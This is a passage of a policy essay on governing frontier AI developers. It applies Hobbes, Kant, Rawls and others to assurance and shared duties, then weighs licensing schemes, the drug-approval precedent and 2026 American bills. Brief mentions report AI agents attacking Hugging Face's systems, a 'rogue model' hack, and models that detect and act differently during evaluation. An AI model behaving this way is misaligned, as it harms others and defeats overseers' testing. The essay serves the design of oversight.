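Hume's solution depends on officials who are "indifferent persons" to most of society and content with their own position. He thought they would enforce the rules, and settle disputes about them, more fairly than the people involved. President Trump described the signatories of the White House Accord as executives who police each other, and such executives are the opposite of indifferent. A government agency is closer to indifferent, although its staff may hope for jobs at the companies and the politicians who oversee it may want the country's developers to win.

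### Who has to go first?

In *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes considers an agreement in which one person must deliver before the other. Without a government, he argues, any reasonable suspicion makes the agreement void, because the first person has no assurance that the other will follow. Once a common power can force both to perform, that fear is no longer reasonable, and the first person must deliver. The government's power therefore helps to create the duty by removing the excuse for not acting on it.

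Hobbes thought that people have duties even without a government. He writes that the laws of nature, his name for rules of peace such as fairness and keeping one's word, always bind people to want those rules to prevail and to make a sincere effort toward that end. They don't always require people to act on the rules, because anyone who did so alone would "make himself a prey to others". But Hobbes says that a person who is sufficiently assured that others will follow the rules, and still breaks them, is choosing war.

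A competitor clause has a similar structure, since a company promises restraint on condition that its rivals show some too. But Hobbes excuses a party only if its suspicion comes from something new, because a danger that didn't stop people from promising can't excuse them from performing. The six companies that signed the White House Accord knew that no agency would enforce it, so by Hobbes's rule, none of them could later break it for that reason. A signatory would need fresh evidence about a rival, for example that the rival had dismissed its auditor.

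The excuse also rests on the right to defend one's life, which Hobbes thought nobody could give up. A developer that waits two months loses sales. Even if it went bankrupt, its employees would find other work and its creditors would sell its models. Executives who call restraint suicidal are using a metaphor, which doesn't give a developer a right of self-defence.

Hobbes believed that only two things could strengthen a promise: fear of the consequences of breaking it, and pride in not needing to break it. He thought such pride was too rare to rely on, especially among people who pursue wealth, and wrote that "Covenants without the sword are but words". He seems to have exaggerated somewhat. Wang and colleagues found evidence that AI companies had partly kept the promises they made to the White House from 2023, though most companies showed no evidence of protecting model weights.

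### Kant's duty to accept public law

Like Hobbes, Kant held that nobody has to leave other people's possessions alone unless those people guarantee to do the same (*Kant's Philosophy of Law*, a translation of his 1797 *Doctrine of Right*). But he also argued that people who can't avoid dealing with one another have a duty to live under public law, and may force others to join them. In *The Postulate of Public Right*, Capps and Rivers (2024) emphasise that Kant treated this as a postulate of practical reason and did not infer it from experience of how violent people are.

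Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, explains how Kant's problem differs from Hobbes's. Hobbes worried that nobody would carry out their side of an agreement first, for fear of being cheated. Kant's concern is that if I respect your property without assurance that you will respect mine, I let you use me for your purposes, and no private person can have a right to demand that. This is true even among good people, because nobody has a duty to assume that the others are good.

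Ripstein identifies three things that private people can't do for themselves, however decent they are:

- They can't place new duties on others by their own decision. Only a legislature that acts for everyone can authorise that.
- They can't rightfully enforce claims to property or contracts, because the other side may treat this as an attack. An executive has to enforce such claims in everyone's name.
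- They can't settle a dispute about how a rule applies, because neither side's judgement binds the other. A court has to decide.

A private association can't fill these gaps, because it has only the powers that its members give it. Even if the Frontier Model Forum wrote an excellent safety standard, a company outside the Forum would have no duty to follow it merely because the members had agreed on it. Proving that the standard benefits every company wouldn't help, because on Kant's view, others may not force you into an arrangement just because it is good for you.

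Kant's argument about assurance covers only acquired rights, such as property and contracts, so it doesn't permit a developer to race until its rivals give it guarantees. People have a right to their own bodies without having to guarantee anything first. A model that helps somebody spread a disease endangers bodies, and most of the people at risk have never threatened the developer. On Kant's argument, a developer can insist that its rivals reciprocate when it gives up commercial advantages, but it can't make public safety depend on what they do.

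Even a duty that doesn't depend on reciprocity may need a judge. Ripstein asks whether I wrong you if you are standing at the edge of a cliff and I startle you with a shout. Everyone agrees that I may not push you, but people can disagree in good faith about the shout. They could disagree in the same way about a model that raises the chance of an epidemic by one in 100,000. Private law requires people to take the care that a reasonable person would take, so that one person's safety doesn't depend on another's opinion of how much care is enough. California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, leave each company to propose how much risk is acceptable.

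Hobbes thought that no one is a fit judge in their own cause, and that a judge who gains more from one side's victory has taken "an unavoidable bribe". If one party may judge its own case, so may the other, and the dispute never ends. Five developers with five different risk thresholds are in much the same position, since each judges its own case.

Kant's argument doesn't depend on the parties' motives, so it applies even to a company that cares only about profit. But it requires that the parties' independence matter for its own sake, which is true of people but much less clearly true of companies. Because public law creates companies, a company has less reason than a person to object when the law attaches conditions to what it does.

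### Why willing parties may need penalties

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguished two problems that the economist Amartya Sen had described a few years earlier. The isolation problem arises because people choose separately, and the prisoner's dilemma is the standard case. They solve it by finding and adopting the binding arrangement that would be best for all of them. The assurance problem is to convince each person afterwards that the others are keeping to the arrangement.

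Suppose a town votes to pay for a flood wall. Every household may be willing to contribute, but many will hold back if they suspect their neighbours aren't paying. Rawls thought this could happen even in a society where everyone wants to be fair and knows that the others do too. Because people can't see everything their neighbours do, suspicion can spread until a scheme that everybody supports breaks down. A system of penalties removes the reason for suspicion, and in a just society the government might rarely have to impose them.

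Developer A can learn from an inspector's report that developer B was careful last month. If there is also a penalty for cheating, and A knows that B would lose more by cheating than it could gain, A can predict B's behaviour next month without knowing anything about B's character. Rawls's argument thus depends less on goodwill than one might expect from his description of citizens as fair-minded.

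Goodwill affects how large the penalty must be. Among people who want to comply, like Rawls's citizens, a small fine can be enough because it only has to reassure them that others will comply too. But a legislature that assumes developers are like this will set fines far too low if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Rawls later hoped that citizens could reassure one another partly by giving public reasons that people with other religions and philosophies could accept. Thrasher and Vallier, in *The Fragility of Consensus*, argue that this practice is too fragile to provide that reassurance. Public statements are probably even weaker evidence among AI developers, because a careless company can easily copy a careful one's language about safety.

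### Who has to do what?

Assurance is little use to companies that don't know what each of them is supposed to do. Onora O'Neill has made this point about human rights since the 1980s, notably in *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996). Everybody has a duty not to torture, so a torture victim can say who wronged her even where the courts have collapsed. But a hungry person with a right to food can't say who has failed her until some institution gives particular people the job of feeding her.

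Boot, in *Subsistence Needs and Individual Duties*, reaches a similar conclusion about poverty. He argues that until institutions match people in need with people who must help them, most duties to help are duties of virtue. These are real duties, but nobody can claim the help as a right or enforce it by law. Boot traces the difficulty to Cicero, who observed that one person's resources are limited while the number of people who need them is endless.

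A developer's duty not to release a recklessly dangerous model resembles the duty not to torture, because it is clear who has it. Other safety work is more like supplying food, where it is less clear who must act. Somebody should help hospitals defend themselves against AI-assisted cyberattacks, look for criminals who spread their requests across several companies' models, and pay for safety research that everyone can use, but each company can truthfully say that another company could do it.

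The same difficulty arises when companies must reduce a combined risk. Suppose the public could tolerate the added risk from three new models, and five companies each plan to release one. Two companies must hold back their models, but the people at risk can't tell which two owe it to them to do so. O'Neill's argument applies whenever several parties could do what is needed and nothing singles out one of them. It is at least as strong for profit-seeking rivals as for individuals, since each company gains if a competitor holds back instead.

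Wringe (2014), in *From Global Collective Obligations to Institutional Obligations*, thinks the public can be wronged even before an institution has divided up the work of protecting it. He imagines a starving person in a failed state, where neither the neighbours nor the government can help. If she had no right to food because nobody in particular had to feed her, rights would stop protecting people when they most needed protection. Wringe concludes that the duty falls on humanity as a whole, as a last resort. By the same reasoning, people endangered by the combined risk from AI already have a complaint against the developers together, but they need an institution to turn it into a claim against a particular company.

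### Goodin and Shue on sharing the work

Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that when people's interests depend on what a group does, the group must organise a scheme to protect those people, and its members must do the parts the scheme assigns them. In *The State as a Moral Agent* (1989), he presented the state as the body best placed to organise its citizens' shared responsibilities and carry them out on the citizens' behalf. When the state compels someone to contribute, it makes them do something they already had a duty to do.

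The public clearly depends on what frontier developers do, so Goodin's case for organising them is strong. But a regulator can't discharge developers' duties as fully as an ambulance service discharges citizens' duties to accident victims. Citizens do their part by paying taxes for the service, and the crew does the rest. A developer can pay a public agency to test its model, but its own engineers still choose the training data, guard the weights and decide whether to mention a worrying result.

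Henry Shue gave two further reasons for institutions in *Mediating Duties* (1988), an article about universal rights. He accepted that everyone can respect everyone else's rights by leaving them alone, but saw that nobody can provide food and shelter for all of humanity, so people must divide up this work. Institutions make it far more efficient by coordinating individual efforts that would otherwise achieve little. They also give people respite, because people can do their share by supporting a good institution and still have time for their own lives. They would have no such time if they had to respond personally to every need.

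The efficiency argument applies to developers with little change. If five companies each check the other four, they need 20 inspections, while a single inspector needs five. With ten companies, the numbers are 90 and ten. With a single inspector, each company also has to reveal its secrets only once, and doesn't have to reveal them to a competitor.

Companies do not need respite from duties in the way people do. Lichtenberg notes in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"* that critics of duties to help strangers worry that such duties will take over our lives, but a company has no private life to protect. Shue counted transnational companies among the institutions that could help people meet these duties, not among the overburdened people. A careful developer does need relief from losing customers to careless rivals, but this is a matter of dividing costs fairly. A common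 rule would remove most of the cost that Gan calculated for a developer that delays alone, though every developer would still have to be careful.

Relief may still be important for people inside the companies. A safety researcher who believes that only her objections protect the public from a dangerous release carries a burden no employee should bear for long. An outside body with the power to stop the release would take on some of that burden.

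### Duties to build institutions and to use them

If institutions do all this, the companies may have a duty to create them. Wringe defends two principles about this, which he limits to "stringent" obligations, those whose breach would violate many people's basic rights:

- If a group has such an obligation and is unlikely to meet it without organisation, each member must promote a form of organisation that would work, as far as it can.
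- If the group already has suitable organisation, each member must do what is necessary to meet the obligation through it.

Both duties are pro tanto, meaning they always count but other reasons can outweigh them. Wringe derives them from Kant's idea that we should act as if we were making laws for a community in which everyone fulfils their duties. A lawmaker who wants a group to meet its obligation must also want the means, and a group can act only through its members. If the group can succeed only by organising, its members' efforts to organise are part of the means.

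Wringe considers a case that resembles Anthropic's argument against stopping alone, in which the other members become less likely to do their part when one member does its own. He replies that this member then has a stronger duty not to do its part, because the group is more likely to succeed if it doesn't. A developer could use this reply only if it had evidence that its restraint would make rivals less careful. In Gan's main case, rivals slowed down a little when one developer did.

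The second principle asks companies to support institutions that are far from ideal, but only where those institutions are good enough to meet the obligation. California's law doesn't limit the total risk, so even full compliance doesn't show that a developer has done its part in controlling that risk. The first principle still applies, and the developer should be pressing for something better. Wringe also allows for several institutions instead of one, so the duty to organise doesn't by itself favour a single regulator for the whole industry.

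### Can rules weaken conscience?

Some economists and psychologists worry that when an authority attaches a price to bad behaviour, people stop thinking of it as wrong. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this at ten Israeli day-care centres in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Six of the centres began fining parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents apparently came to see lateness as a service they could buy.

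A developer could easily treat a $1 million fine likewise, as the price of skipping a test. Ripstein's account of Kant suggests a remedy. If I take your pen, you still have a right to it, and I must return or replace it. Any penalty is added to that duty, so paying it doesn't turn the theft into a purchase. Similarly, a regulator can require a company that skipped a test to carry it out, and to withdraw the model until it has, so that paying the fine doesn't release the company from the test.

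Some companies will surely do only what the rules require and consider their duty done. But American courts generally treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of care but not proof of it, so a company that obeyed every rule can still lose a negligence case. Kant also separated what the law may enforce from what virtue requires. A good regulator would encourage companies to report dangers that its rules don't cover, and would not promise them immunity for following a checklist.

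The day-care parents also weren't competing with one another. When competition puts conscientious managers at a disadvantage, a common rule can make it easier for them to act on their conscience. A safety director who wants two more months of testing has a better chance of getting them if the company's rivals must wait as well.

### Power without legitimacy

An agency could make developers obey without having any right to. Fear is also a poor basis for its power. In an essay on the principles of government, Hume pointed out that people have reason to fear a ruler, or to hope for favours, only if the ruler already has authority over others. An order to withdraw a model works because judges, cloud-computing companies and the developer's own staff expect one another to respect it. If they came to see the agency as a tool of one company or politician, that expectation could weaken, along with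 the assurance it gives rival developers.

Kant's objection goes further, because he would reject unauthorised power even if it worked. Ripstein argues that officials who act without a general law merely impose their own choices. If they can change the rules to suit a particular case, "there is only force, not law". The Trump administration's demand that Anthropic suspend access to a model, for example, gave other companies little idea what the government would require of them. The National Security Agency's power to judge models by its own secret standard is tolerable while participation is voluntary. A compulsory scheme would need published rules, made by a legislature or under its authority, and a court that could overrule the agency.

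Citizens can vote out a government that regulates badly, but people in other countries who face the same risk from the same models cannot. A national regulator can therefore have full authority over the companies in its territory without representing everyone those companies endanger.

### Coordination without a regulator

People sometimes coordinate without an authority. Hume described two men in a rowing boat who keep time without promising to. The philosopher David Lewis developed the idea in *Convention* (1969). A convention, such as driving on the left, is roughly a pattern of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and prefer to do the same.

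In *On the State's Duty to Create a Just World Order*, Belić (2018) uses Hume and Lewis to challenge the assumption that coordination requires a central authority. She argues that people could have coordinated by convention up to the point where a government could emerge, and that customary international law does something similar for states. She thinks conventions can help in the transition towards authoritative institutions, and does not conclude that they make such institutions obsolete.

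Safety frameworks fit this pattern fairly well. They spread among developers before California made them compulsory, so lawmakers could write an existing practice into law and companies already had some experience with it.

A convention can keep drivers on the same side of the road because no driver gains from being the only one on the wrong side. A developer, however, may gain a great deal from being the only one that skips its tests, and a convention can't remove that temptation. On Kant's view, a convention also doesn't bind a newcomer who never joined it. Developers can settle many routine matters by convention, such as the format of a test report or the meaning of a technical term. They need an institution when somebody has to lose money or when one company refuses to take part.

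### Five functions of an oversight body

These arguments supply five functions against which to judge an oversight body for AI, each with its own test:

- Allocate. For every task the companies share, the body names who must do it. People at risk should be able to find out which company has to act.
- Specify. It decides how much care is enough, so that two companies with equally dangerous models have to meet the same standard.
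- Assure. It gives each developer good reason to believe that the others are complying, and detects a breach before the company responsible can build a decisive lead.
- Enforce. It makes cheating cost more than a company could expect to gain, and still requires the company to do what it failed to do.
- Share burdens. It divides the costs of caution fairly, so that a developer doesn't fall behind because it was careful.

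## What would a licensing body change?

A frontier developer in the United States can now generally release a model unless somebody finds a reason to stop it. A licensing law would require the developer to get a public body's permission first. When nobody can tell whether a new model is safe, the company would then bear a delay instead of the public bearing the risk.

The idea became prominent in 2023. That May, Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that he would favour an agency to license the most capable models. Two months later, Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues made a fuller case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, that developers struggle to stop people misusing a model after its release, and that capabilities spread quickly to other companies. They recommended safety standards, compulsory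 registration and reporting, and a regulator that could enforce the standards, perhaps by licensing the release of frontier models or even their development.

China already makes companies complete a security assessment before they offer generative AI to the public. That assessment is mostly a check for banned content, while the American bills of 2026 concern catastrophic risk.

### From application to withdrawal

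A licensing process has seven stages: coverage, application, evaluation, decision, conditions, monitoring, and suspension or withdrawal. Each stage serves at least one of the five functions of an oversight body, and each can fail.

The legislature allocates the duty by deciding who needs a licence. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, doesn't license models, but it shows how much depends on the wording. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), the bill covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "very large" developers, which in the past three years both took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. An independent laboratory that spent $20 billion on a model for its own research, and sold nothing, would fall into the lowest tier. The bill also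 lets the responsible official raise the thresholds but not lower them (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If cheaper training methods let smaller companies build dangerous models, the official couldn't extend the heavier duties to them.

The applicant then submits a safety case. Suppose company A argues that its model can't help a novice make a dangerous virus. It has to describe the tests that support this claim, show that its safeguards would resist a determined user and admit what it hasn't tested. The law has to specify how strong this evidence must be, because if each applicant could choose its own threshold, the regulator would merely be approving standards that companies set for themselves.

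Evaluators under the FRONTIER Act would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to help develop new cancer drugs could therefore pass while an equally dangerous model that wrote advertisements failed. If either model helped cause an epidemic, the people who died might have gained little from it. A fixed ceiling on the chance of a mass-casualty incident would hold both models to the same limit, although nobody can yet measure that chance precisely.

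Independent evaluation can give company B assurance about rival A's tests without B having to take A's word for them or see A's secrets, provided that B trusts the evaluator. Evaluators need access to unpublished records, staff and systems. The FRONTIER Act would give them that access, and their reports would have to describe any material limits on it. They also need good methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules because its evaluations and audits rely on methods that don't yet exist. Some existing tests may also mislead, because a model that can tell it is being tested might behave better. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that models could frequently tell a test from ordinary use.

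Companies can't ignore the standard if the regulator decides whether their models can be released. That decision needs a deadline, because otherwise a slow regulator could block a company without formally refusing a licence. But if the law treats a missed deadline as approval, an understaffed regulator will let through models it hasn't examined. A safer law would keep the model off the market until the regulator decided, and give the company the right to ask a court to order a prompt decision.

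A regulator can usually attach conditions to a licence instead of simply granting or refusing it. It could require a company to offer its model to a few thousand users first, demand better protection for the weights, or forbid the company to publish them. It could also assign work that no company would otherwise be responsible for, such as finding criminals who use several companies' models, and make every licence-holder pay towards it in proportion to its sales. If the first applicant pays to develop a test that its rivals then use for free, it bears too much of the cost. The regulator could make later applicants refund part of that cost, much as the EU does with chemical tests.

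Monitoring has to continue after approval because the company may retrain the model or give it new tools, and users may find ways around its safeguards. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to think it had occurred, while California allows 15 days. Evaluators of the largest companies would report at least every six months.

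A public register of licences would let company A check whether company B has a valid licence, even though A may never see B's test results. Confidential reports can't give A that assurance. The assurance would be weaker if the law covered only released models, because B could keep its most capable model in-house and build a decisive lead in secret.

A licensing body can enforce its rules by suspending or withdrawing licences. A company that loses its licence loses the income from its model, so withdrawal deters large companies better than most fines do. The regulator may hesitate to withdraw a licence once hospitals and banks depend on the model, but it could start by ordering the company to block new customers or switch off one dangerous function. No order can recall weights that a company has already published, because the copies are on other people's computers. A regulator should therefore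 demand stronger evidence of safety before it lets a company publish weights than before it lets the company sell access.

### Why skipping the tests stops paying

If developers don't need a license before release, one that skips two months of tests reaches its customers two months sooner. A licensing body should prevent this by refusing any application that lacks the test results.

Suppose a review takes three months. Company A tests for two months, applies, and starts selling after five months. Company B applies at once without testing. If the regulator doesn't notice the missing tests, B starts selling after three months, two months ahead of A. If the regulator notices, it refuses the application after three months. B must then test for two months and wait three more for a second review, so it starts selling after eight months, three months behind A. If the regulator catches four in ten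 such applications, B gains no time on average.

In general, if the tests take *t* months and the review takes *r* months, skipping the tests no longer saves time on average once the chance of detection reaches *t*/(*t* + *r*). With two months of tests and a one-month review, the regulator would have to catch two in three companies that skip the tests, because a shorter review means a refused company loses less time. A fast regulator has to detect more of the skipped tests than a slow one, or add a penalty, such as making any company that concealed missing tests wait a year before applying again.

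The licensing requirement also helps in an assurance game. Company A doesn't have to worry that Company B will put an untested model on the market next week, because B can't legally do so.

### The precedent of drug approval

The United States introduced review of new drugs before sale in two steps, each after a disaster. In 1937, a Tennessee company sold a drug called sulfanilamide dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company had not tested the liquid's safety, and no law required it to. The liquid killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The next year, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to send evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. But they could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

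In 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. The law at the time let companies sell a new drug unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the company's evidence inadequate and kept the drug off the market by repeatedly asking for more. Meanwhile, doctors in other countries discovered that thalidomide had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies. In 1962, Congress required the FDA to approve each new drug before its sale, and required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

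Today a drug passes two gates:

1. A company invents a compound and tests it in the laboratory and on animals. It doesn't need the FDA's approval for this research.
2. Before testing the drug on people, it sends the FDA its results and a plan for the trials, then waits 30 days. The FDA can stop the trials from starting.
3. It tests the drug on people in three phases, usually with more people in each.
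4. It applies for permission to sell. The FDA's reviewers can reanalyse the data from the trials, and they normally aim to decide within ten months of accepting an application for review, or six for an urgent drug.
5. After approval, the company reports side effects. The FDA can require new studies or warnings and can withdraw its approval.

Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Companies still spend heavily on trials because a rival that skipped them could not lawfully sell its drug. They compete fiercely, but over who can get good evidence sooner.

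Requiring approval before sale does not slow the research that comes before it, and can even intensify that research. Under a 1984 law, the first company to apply to sell a generic copy of a drug while challenging its patent could get 180 days without competition from other generic makers. By 2003, applicants' representatives were camping outside an FDA building, some for more than three weeks, to be first to submit their applications. If every AI developer had to wait three months for a licence, the one that finished its research first would still usually be the first to sell. While it waited, it might even train its next model on the computing power that customers weren't yet using.

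For drugs, this is mostly an advantage, because an untested compound in a locked freezer harms nobody. But an unreleased AI model can do harm from inside a data centre, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face's systems. Somebody could also steal the model. An AI licence that covered only release would not address these dangers, and in Gan's model it would do little to change the speed of capability research. A closer equivalent to the drug system would add a review before a developer used a highly capable model internally, particularly for AI research. An official could check the security of the weights and the limits on what the model could do, as the FDA checks a plan for human trials.

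Drug approval has drawbacks too. Sam Peltzman estimated in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year. Critics replied that the number was already falling before the law and also fell in other countries. Peltzman's estimate may be too high, but patients can die while waiting for a good drug. Delaying a useful AI model could cause deaths in the same way.

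A drug trial measures something that happens often enough to count, such as how many patients recover. Evaluators can't test for AI catastrophes this way, so they have to infer a small chance of disaster from a model's capabilities and safeguards. An AI licence will therefore rest on weaker evidence than a drug licence for some time.

### The American bills

In early December 2026, Congress had three leading proposals: the FRONTIER Act; the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer; and the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Only MONITOR would create a true licence, because companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

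An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes close to creating a licensing body. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed it in September 2025. It would keep advanced AI systems out of interstate commerce until they met safety criteria, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Energy Department would run the tests and could bring in outside evaluators. The stated purposes in U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) are to give Congress evidence for future regulation and to help it protect the public.

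| Proposal | Who must prove safety | Who evaluates | Can the government block release? | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | The developer, to get approval | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Yes, until it approves the model | No permission to release |
| Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | The developer, by meeting the criteria | Energy Department, with outside evaluators | Yes, until the model meets the criteria | At least $1 million a day |
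| SAFE AI Act (November outline) | The developer, through its safety framework | Outside evaluators, under government oversight | Yes, in a serious and immediate danger | Civil penalties |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The largest developers, to a private evaluator; the government, to justify an emergency order | Private evaluators licensed by the government | Yes, temporarily | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for breaching an emergency order |
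| Senate negotiators' draft (September) | The developer, if the commerce secretary asks | Still in dispute | Yes, subject to challenge in court | A block on release |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | The government, in court | Evaluators who need no licence | Only for an imminent catastrophic risk | A court order |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June. Their Bloomberg Government article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), presented the draft as a single national framework. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal proposal yet for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act, as it stood in July, still barred states from imposing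 new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, in order to displace laws like California's. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to this restriction and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Hashim and colleagues point out that Trahan's later revision leaves stronger state laws in place, but they still consider it the least prescriptive of the three leading bills.

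Two parts of the July text resemble a licence. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, but not the model's safety. The fine for failing to file is $10,000 a day, a trivial sum for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years. The bill's actual licences are for the evaluators, which it calls independent verification organisations.

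An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a fresh finding. At a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. This is closer to the drug law of 1938 than to that of 1962, because a company may go ahead unless an official finds a reason to stop it. Unlike a licence for release alone, though, it also covers models that a company uses only internally.

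The largest companies could easily afford the bill's ordinary fines. The smallest company that would count as "very large" under the bill has average revenue of about $4.6 million a day, so a fine of $1 million a day would take more than a fifth of its revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the same fine is 0.7% of a day's revenue, and the $10 million fine for breaching an emergency order is about 7%. That company's executives would probably worry more about the bill's criminal charges for wilful breaches of emergency orders.

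*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as a minimum standard that states may exceed. The Act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks. Maloy said developers should be able "to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. That resembles a duty to present a safety case, but the power to stop a model would apply only to serious and immediate danger. A company with weak evidence of safety might therefore still be able to release a model that a licensing body would refuse.

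Such a scheme depends on the meaning of words like "immediate" and "imminent". The July FRONTIER text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because a catastrophic risk is only a risk of disaster, a court could read this as covering almost any dangerous model, or could insist on signs that a disaster was about to happen. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* warns that emergency powers may be of little use unless officials know what evidence triggers them and somebody has tested the shutdown procedure. The same criticism applies to July's "kill switch" bill, which would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). A power to shut down a model differs from a licence because the company doesn't need permission to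 start.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. The government could also block a model it judged unsafe, though the decision could be challenged in federal court. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) explains that the senators disagreed about who should test the models, and that Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. The draft would have overridden state AI laws. The bill would create a licence if every company had to supply proof of reasonable steps before releasing a model, whereas leaving the secretary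 to ask each company for that proof would amount to supervision.

Anthropic circulated a weaker draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. A month earlier, its chief executive had asked for binding limits on the whole industry. If the government had to convince a court before each intervention, rivals would have little assurance that anyone had checked a model before its release.

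In a joint letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups asked that the government, not AI companies, set the safety standards and that independent audits be compulsory. All three leading bills go some way towards meeting these demands.

The executive branch has meanwhile used an existing kind of licence. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. That would give rivals more assurance than a letter to one company does. The July FRONTIER text went further by making its emergency orders the only way any federal official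 could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

All of this requires an office to carry it out. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that one line in the July bill's definitions creates the official who would license evaluators and write most of the rules. The bill's fees on developers would cover only the cost of registration. The FDA, by contrast, has used fees from drug companies to hire reviewers since 1992. An AI regulator with few staff would either delay every applicant or rely heavily on what the applicants told it.

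### A British regulator

Britain has no licensing body for AI. Its AI Security Institute, part of a government department, is experienced in testing frontier models, but developers give it access voluntarily. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but its government had published no bill by the end of 2025.

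Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed an AI Authority in a bill he introduced in 2023 and again in 2025. It would mainly have coordinated existing regulators and accredited independent auditors. A stronger bill would give the Institute's testing a statutory basis and let a regulator refuse permission to release a model in Britain. The Institute's staff could do much of the evaluation immediately, which is a large advantage over a new American office. But the British market is small enough that a developer might release its model only elsewhere, so the threat of refusal would be weaker than in the United States or the EU.

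### Private regulators

The FRONTIER Act's evaluators are based on a rival design, in which the government licenses regulators instead of models. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describe it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable rate of accidents. Private organisations then apply for licences to regulate, and each develops its own rules and tests to achieve those results. Every developer must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The government checks the results and can revoke the licence of a regulator that fails to achieve them.

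Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer that joined a government-approved private body and followed its standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused with its models. A developer could also stay out and keep its ordinary liability. This gives companies a reason to join, but the most reckless company might decline, and the others would then have no assurance about its conduct.

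The main argument for private regulators is that they could learn faster than a public agency. They can pay salaries closer to those of AI companies, change a test without months of public consultation, and try different methods at the same time. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) makes this case in a paper on the Great American AI Act, calling private evaluators "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Hadfield and Clark add that one private regulator could work in several countries if each government approved it, which would save a developer from repeating similar tests for every country.

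But developers may prefer a lenient evaluator to a good one. If four evaluators are strict and one is lenient, all five developers can hire the lenient one. With so few possible customers, an evaluator that offended one large developer could lose a big share of its income. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could shop around. Moody's later downgraded to junk 73% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

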